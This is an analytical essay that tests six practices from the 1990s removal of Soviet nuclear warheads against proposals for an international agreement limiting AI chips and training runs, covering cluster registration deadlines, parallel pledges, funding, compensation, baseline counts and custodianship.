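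Growth in the stock of chips would make part of the job easier, because older chips would become a smaller share of the total. Suppose that from some date every new chip came with secure hardware, that computing capacity kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, and that no old chips broke or were retired. The older chips would make up 1 ÷ 2.6, or 38 percent, of total capacity after one year, 15 percent after two years, and 6 percent after three.

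However, if the stock is about 50 million H100-equivalents when the new chips arrive, there would still be 50 million without secure hardware three years later, enough for 250 hidden networks of 200,000 each. Better algorithms would also have made each one more useful for training. Governments would have to guard, buy or destroy these chips, because no update could give them locks as strong as those on the new chips.

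## Which lessons of the 1990s carry over

A practice that worked for warheads will work for chips only if the condition that made it work also holds for chips. This section tests six practices from the post-Soviet removals in this way. The verdicts are inferences from the historical record and the AI proposals.

### Remove the most dangerous and portable items first

Moscow collected its tactical warheads before its strategic ones. The Alma-Ata agreement gave Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus until July 1, 1992, to move the tactical warheads to central bases next to the factories that would dismantle them (Council of Europe, *Agreements establishing the Commonwealth of Independent States*, 1994). In February, Sergei Zelentsov, the general in charge of the transfer, said the Russian government wanted to finish by May, according to Skootsky's *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament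 1991-1994* (1995). The last shipment left Ukraine on May 5.

Moving tactical warheads before strategic ones worked because the weapons that were easiest to steal were also the easiest to move. Tactical warheads were small, and some of the older ones had weak locks. A strategic warhead on a missile in a silo was much harder to steal or use, so its removal could wait.

The most dangerous clusters of AI chips are also the hardest to move. A very large cluster can exceed the MIRI draft's training limit within hours, but it is too big to carry off in a vehicle. Sixteen H100s would fit in a van, but they would take far longer to reach the limit. Scher and colleagues therefore start with the largest clusters, and an appendix to their draft sets deadlines for registering them.

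| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Deadline | Time for the smallest in the group to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely follow the time that the smallest cluster in each group would need to break the rule. Larger clusters in the same group would have time to spare. A cluster of just under 10,000 H100s performs about 10¹⁹ operations a second, so in ten days (864,000 seconds) it could perform

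10¹⁹ × 864,000 = 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations,

nearly nine times the limit. A cluster of just under 1,000 could do the same in 100 days. At the top of the scale, even one day is long, since a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents could reach the limit in 33 minutes. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by asking governments to track every cluster above 1,000 before the agreement takes effect.

The schedule also conflicts with Article V, which would require governments to register and consolidate every covered cluster within 120 days. Negotiators would have to choose between a deadline that governments may be unable to meet and one that leaves small clusters unregistered for two years.

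Leaving the most portable chips alone for two years is risky, because the owner of 90 chips could sell them in small lots and a buyer could reassemble them elsewhere. Scher and colleagues propose sending officials to the major data centers on the first day to prevent chip smuggling. Article V also forbids owners to split up clusters to escape the rules, but inspectors can hardly enforce that at sites they haven't found. A temporary freeze on sales and transfers of AI chips, whatever the size of the cluster, would help to keep these chips from being dispersed.

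The Soviet practice therefore carries over with some changes. Inspectors should start with the chips that could do the most harm soonest, and governments should keep portable chips where they are until they are registered.

### Make parallel pledges before a treaty is ready

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged nuclear arms pledges over eight days in autumn 1991, after negotiating START I, with interruptions, for nine years. On September 27, Bush said the United States would withdraw its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads from around the world and destroy them. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same.

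On October 5, Gorbachev promised to destroy the Soviet Union's nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and tactical missile warheads, and to put its naval tactical weapons into storage. He also said he would take 503 long-range missiles off alert, halt nuclear tests for a year, and reduce Soviet strategic forces to 5,000 warheads, 1,000 fewer than START I allowed. Neither president needed the other's signature or a legislature's vote to make these commitments.

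They could move this fast because the weapons were no longer worth much to their owners. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) recounts that a study by the American military's Joint Staff had recommended eliminating nuclear artillery. The shells were expensive and prone to problems, and more accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff strongly opposed the idea, but the coup attempt of August 1991 convinced Bush that instability in the Soviet Union was a serious threat. Even if Moscow had broken its word, the United States would have lost only shells that its military no longer wanted.

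The pledges left out inspections for the sake of speed. In February 1993 the Russian defense ministry said it had put all the navy's tactical weapons into storage, and other governments had to take its word or rely on their intelligence services. A missile taken off alert can also easily be put back on. An American official said that month that Russia had taken about 600 strategic missiles off alert but had removed only about 220 of them from their launchers, according to Skootsky.

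Leading AI chips are valuable, whereas the artillery shells that Bush and Gorbachev pledged to give up were obsolete. If the United States stopped training larger models because China promised to do the same, and China broke the promise, the United States could lose its lead. Each government would take a risk that Bush and Gorbachev did not take with their shells if it relied only on the other's pledge to stop training.

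Other steps would require much less of the two governments. Scher and colleagues would begin with a promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI. In their second stage, the governments would confidentially tell each other once a year where their data centers are and how much capacity each center has. Satellites can already find the largest sites, so disclosing those would reveal little. The governments could also promise not to build secret data centers. The United States and China set some precedent in 2024, when they agreed to limits on AI's control over nuclear weapons.

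Chips that developers no longer use to train leading models may be the nearest equivalent of the artillery shells. The two governments could each promise to have the largest companies destroy their retired chips under supervision instead of selling them. The companies would lose some resale income, but fewer chips would end up in small, hard-to-find clusters.

The 1990s practice of making parallel pledges carries over to steps that a government can safely take even if the other side cheats. It is poorly suited to limits on AI training, which would need inspectors from the start.

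### Pay for transport, storage and dismantlement

In November 1991 the US Congress passed the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act, usually called the Nunn–Lugar act after its two Senate sponsors. Congress noted in the law's findings, printed in *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), that Gorbachev had asked for Western help in dismantling nuclear weapons and that Bush had proposed to cooperate. The Senate had voted for $500 million, and the House cut this to $400 million. Congress allowed the president to transfer up to that amount from the existing defense budget but provided no new money. The program was to use American technology and technicians as far as feasible. A year later Congress raised the limit to $800 million.

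The United States and Russia signed the first project agreements on June 17, 1992. The United States would supply armored blankets, equipment for responding to nuclear accidents, and containers for uranium and plutonium from dismantled weapons. In August it added conversion kits for the railroad cars that carried warheads, and help with designing a storage building for uranium and plutonium. In October it agreed to give Belarus $5 million worth of disaster equipment and about $10 million to set up export controls, among other things.

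The last tactical warheads had left Ukraine six weeks before the first project agreements, so Nunn–Lugar equipment cannot have moved them. In *Russian Nuclear Weapons*, a July 1992 testimony, GAO said that a shortage of funds had not been a problem and that most of the $400 million was not yet tied to any project.

Spending stayed slow, as the following figures from Skootsky and from GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* show.

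| Date | Planned or authorized | Committed | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1992 | $800 million | not given | less than $22 million |
| March 1993 | $485 million proposed for projects | $31 million | very little |
| June 1994 | $969 million | $223 million | about $50 million |

Two and a half years after the threat reduction act became law, the US program had paid out about 5 percent of what it planned to spend. By then the first trains of strategic warheads had already left Ukraine. The promise of money seems to have influenced Ukraine before most of the money arrived. Ukraine had three main conditions for ratifying START I: help with dismantling, compensation and security guarantees. President Bill Clinton promised Ukraine $175 million for dismantling in January 1993. US spending on threat reduction in the former Soviet Union grew to $6.4 billion over a decade, according to a 2003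 GAO count.

American aid suited countries that could not pay for the work themselves. In February 1993 the leader of Belarus, Stanislav Shushkevich, complained that the high cost of moving the weapons was an obstacle. The companies that own most AI chips can afford such work. The four biggest spenders will invest over $700 billion this year, which means they spend the $400 million that Congress first authorized for the aid in 1991 about every five hours. A public fund to help them install cameras would benefit their shareholders.

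Universities, start-ups and poorer governments are closer to Belarus's position. They might need help to pack, insure and move their chips, and somewhere to put them. Inspectors will need salaries and equipment too. Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare buildings for relocated chips, fit the buildings with tamper-proof cameras and devices that limit network speeds, and train staff before an agreement takes effect.

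The slow start of the Nunn–Lugar program is a good reason to follow that advice. The program took two and a half years to pay out its first $50 million. If the stock of AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would grow elevenfold in that time. Governments should also know what each building is for. They planned the Russian storage facility in 1992, but GAO later found that the executive branch had not made its objectives clear, and suggested that Congress ask how the building would directly affect the dismantling of warheads.

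The practice of paying for consolidation carries over if it is adapted. The money should go to small owners and the inspectorate, and governments should sign the contracts before the deadline periods begin.

### Compensate those who give something up

Ukrainian politicians said openly that they wanted payment. Serhiy Holovaty, a member of parliament, said in January 1992 that his colleagues did not care where the missiles were aimed: "They know that they must get something for them." Belarus was less consistent. In January 1993 Shushkevich said his country sought no special benefits, but a month later his foreign minister was planning talks with Russia about payment for the uranium.

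Reactor fuel solved much of this problem because it had a market price and the two sides could exchange it for warheads in stages.

The same approach would suit the owner of a hundred chips, because the chips have a market price, the owner can use cash, and a government can pay on delivery. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy the chips outright, or let owners keep them in a monitored building, with cheap electricity as an incentive. They also suggest buying broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them and runs them in secret.

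The fuel deal is less useful as a guide to compensating larger losses. A technology company that can no longer train bigger models loses future business, which has no market price. A country that gives up its own AI program would want security and access to other countries' AI, just as Ukraine wanted its borders respected. Ukraine had nothing to withhold after the last warhead left, and the Budapest assurances failed.

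Negotiators could do better with chips than they did with warheads, because most chips would stay where they are. A country could admit inspectors as long as it kept receiving the AI services it had been promised, and suspend inspections if the services stopped. Neither side would ever have delivered everything in return for only a promise. But the exchange would never be finished, so either side could reopen the bargaining at any time.

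Compensation carries over, but it would have to be adapted. A single payment will be enough for small owners, while countries and large companies would need benefits that last as long as their obligations.

### Count before moving

The removals began without a full baseline declaration. The 1990 data exchange left out tactical weapons, and for strategic weapons it listed missiles and bombers instead of warheads. Regular inspections under START I could not begin until the treaty entered into force in December 1994, and by then hundreds of warheads had already gone to Russia.

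Even people close to the weapons had trouble counting them. According to Skootsky, Kravchuk said in January 1992 that the agreement covered 130 nuclear warheads in Ukraine but that "we have counted 176 of them". He must have been counting missiles, since Ukraine had 176 missiles and well over a thousand warheads.

Counts of the tactical weapons were less reliable. In February 1992, Russian specialists said about 6,500 tactical warheads were on their way to Russia. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* puts the number in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus at the end of 1991 at 3,000 or more. The Russian figure may include weapons from other republics, but nobody outside the Russian military can check without an initial inventory.

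Because of this uncertainty, outsiders could not verify that every tactical warhead arrived. In March 1992 there were reports that Kazakhstan's tactical warheads had gone to Iran. Zelentsov denied that any were missing. He was probably right, and no good evidence of a lost warhead has come to light, but other governments could not compare the number that had left Kazakhstan with the number that had been there. Belarus's acting defense minister complained the same month that he had little information about where Russia was taking the weapons or how it would destroy them.

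A baseline turns a later count into evidence. Suppose a country declares 100,000 AI chips on the first day. Over the next year it receives 30,000 new ones from the factories, and inspectors certify the destruction of 5,000 old ones. Inspectors should then find

100,000 + 30,000 − 5,000 = 125,000 chips.

If someone has checked the opening figure of 125,000 chips, inspectors who later count 118,000 know that 7,000 are missing and can start asking where they went. Without that check, they would learn almost nothing from the count.

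Chips need a baseline count even more than warheads did, because factories will keep making them and each new shipment makes it harder to work out how many a country had at the start. Nobody was adding tactical warheads to the stock in Ukraine in 1992, so a late count could at least bound the original number.

The uncertainty is already large. Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, more than six times the size of the hidden network of 200,000 in the earlier example.

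A baseline also has to be recent. By late 1992 the declared figure for mobile missiles in Belarus was a third too low, because more had arrived after the 1990 declaration. The director of the CIA said these missiles were still being deployed in Russia and Belarus as late as December 1991. A baseline for AI chips could also go out of date quickly, since the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

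The MIRI draft almost requires a baseline. Its appendix requires every owner of a covered cluster to report it on the first day, but the report goes to the owner's government, and governments are what other countries would most want to check. Scher and colleagues hope that intelligence agencies will give each side some confidence about the other's chips before the agreement begins. That would help much more with large data centers than with small ones.

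A stricter sequence would stop all transfers, have governments send the Technical Body an opening inventory within days, check it against several years of sales records, and only then allow chips to move. This would take time, and a cheater could hide chips before the freeze began. The sales records are the best protection against that, because makers and distributors made them before there was an agreement to evade.

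Counting first is a warning from the 1990s more than a practice, and it carries over in full.

### Rely on one trusted recipient

All the warheads went to Russia. The official American analysis of the Lisbon Protocol, posted by the Federation of American Scientists, refers to the parties' interest in keeping the former Soviet nuclear forces under "a single unified authority". Because there was one recipient, only one government had to build storage, and the United States knew whom to hold responsible.

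The other republics accepted Russia as the holder of the warheads more than they trusted it. In September 1991 Ukraine's leader, Leonid Kravchuk, opposed moving nuclear weapons from one republic to another, and the president of Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev, said that no single state should control them all. In January 1993 the Russian defense minister demanded that the other three republics with nuclear weapons put them under Russian control, and Ukraine and Kazakhstan refused. Shaposhnikov, who then headed the joint command, said the existing arrangement could not last because the weapons were "controlled by me and I am not a state."

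Soviet warheads could go to a single recipient because the strongest outside power and the recipient wanted the same result, and nobody else could look after the weapons. Neither condition holds for AI chips, since the United States and China would each refuse to let the other hold its chips, and both can run large data centers.

The MIRI draft replaces the single custodian with two supervisors, each with a veto. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The Executive Council would need unanimous agreement to make new decisions.

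One provision of the draft resembles the warhead transfer. A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, either disable its covered clusters or send them abroad to a place whose control arrangements the Council had approved. This might work for a small country. But the United States or China, as a member of the Council, could presumably veto any destination for its own chips, and no one could easily force it to disable them. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, and point to North Korea, which left the NPT and kept its weapons program despite sanctions.

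The paper mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut down each other's clusters, or putting important data centers in third countries that could seize them if a party withdrew. Its draft does not require either.

Only one part of the practice of relying on one recipient carries over. A single body should keep the register, so that there cannot be conflicting records of where a chip is.

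### The verdicts together

| Practice | Condition that made it work | Do chips meet it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous and portable first | The same items were both | No, large clusters are dangerous and small ones are portable | Carries over if changed |
| Parallel pledges | Each side gave up things of little use to it | Yes for disclosure and old chips, no for training | Carries over for cheap steps |
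| Paying for the work | Holders could not afford it | Only small owners and poorer countries | Carries over if changed |
| Compensation | The items had a price and the parties could trade step by step | Yes for small owners, partly for companies and countries | Carries over if changed |
| Counting before moving | Declared missiles gave later counts a reference point, which tactical warheads lacked | Partly, through sales records | Carries over in full |
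| One recipient | Russia and the United States wanted the same result, and only Russia could do the work | No | Does not carry over |

### One case, in unusual circumstances

There is a serious case against drawing any lessons from this history. The consolidation happened only once, and it could easily have failed, in which case people would now draw the opposite lessons from the same decisions. It also happened because a state collapsed and left three poor new countries with weapons they could not launch, and nothing similar has happened to the United States or China.

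Events from 1991 to 1993 support the second point in particular. In December 1991, the Los Angeles Times article *Won't Launch 1st Strike, 4 States Pledge* reported that Kazakhstan seemed unprepared to hand control of its strategic weapons to Russia. A year later, senior Russian officers said Ukraine was trying to break the launch codes and might succeed within six to twelve months. In January 1993, the presidents of the four states met in Minsk and failed to agree on withdrawing the weapons. That April, 162 members of Ukraine's parliament declared that parliament must confirm Ukraine's ownership of the weapons before it could discuss START I.

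The 1990s offer only three cases, but the republics behaved differently, which partly makes up for the small number. Kazakhstan looked reluctant in 1991 but was the first to finish removing its warheads. Belarus looked the most willing: its parliament approved START I by 218 votes to 1 in February 1993, and its leaders kept saying that they wanted the weapons gone. But it finished last, after a new president had halted the withdrawal. Governments' early statements were a poor guide to what they would do, which is one reason to move quickly once a country has agreed, before its leaders change. The three cases are not independent, though, because all three republics dealt with Russia and the United States in the same years.

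The objection also applies more to some of the six lessons than to others. The advice to count before moving rests on arithmetic and would be just as sound if Ukraine had kept its warheads. The claim that large clusters need attention first follows from how fast they can train a model. The lessons about pledges, aid and compensation are weaker because they depend on what persuaded particular governments, and no one can test whether Ukraine would have agreed without the fuel deal or the Nunn–Lugar money.

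The role of the Soviet collapse is the hardest part of the comparison to address. Even the pledges of 1991, which came before the Soviet Union dissolved, followed a coup attempt that had frightened Washington. But governments had prepared some of what they used before the crisis began. The two sides had exchanged data on strategic weapons in 1990, the Joint Staff had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery, and the Soviet military had emptied its depots in the Caucasus and Eastern Europe. Scher and colleagues argue that governments likewise need AI measures ready for when leaders want to act.

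A crisis over AI might provide such a moment, but it could also make consolidation harder. After the Soviet collapse, Moscow and Washington both wanted the warheads moved to Russia. A frightening advance in AI could instead convince Washington and Beijing that they need to keep their chips.
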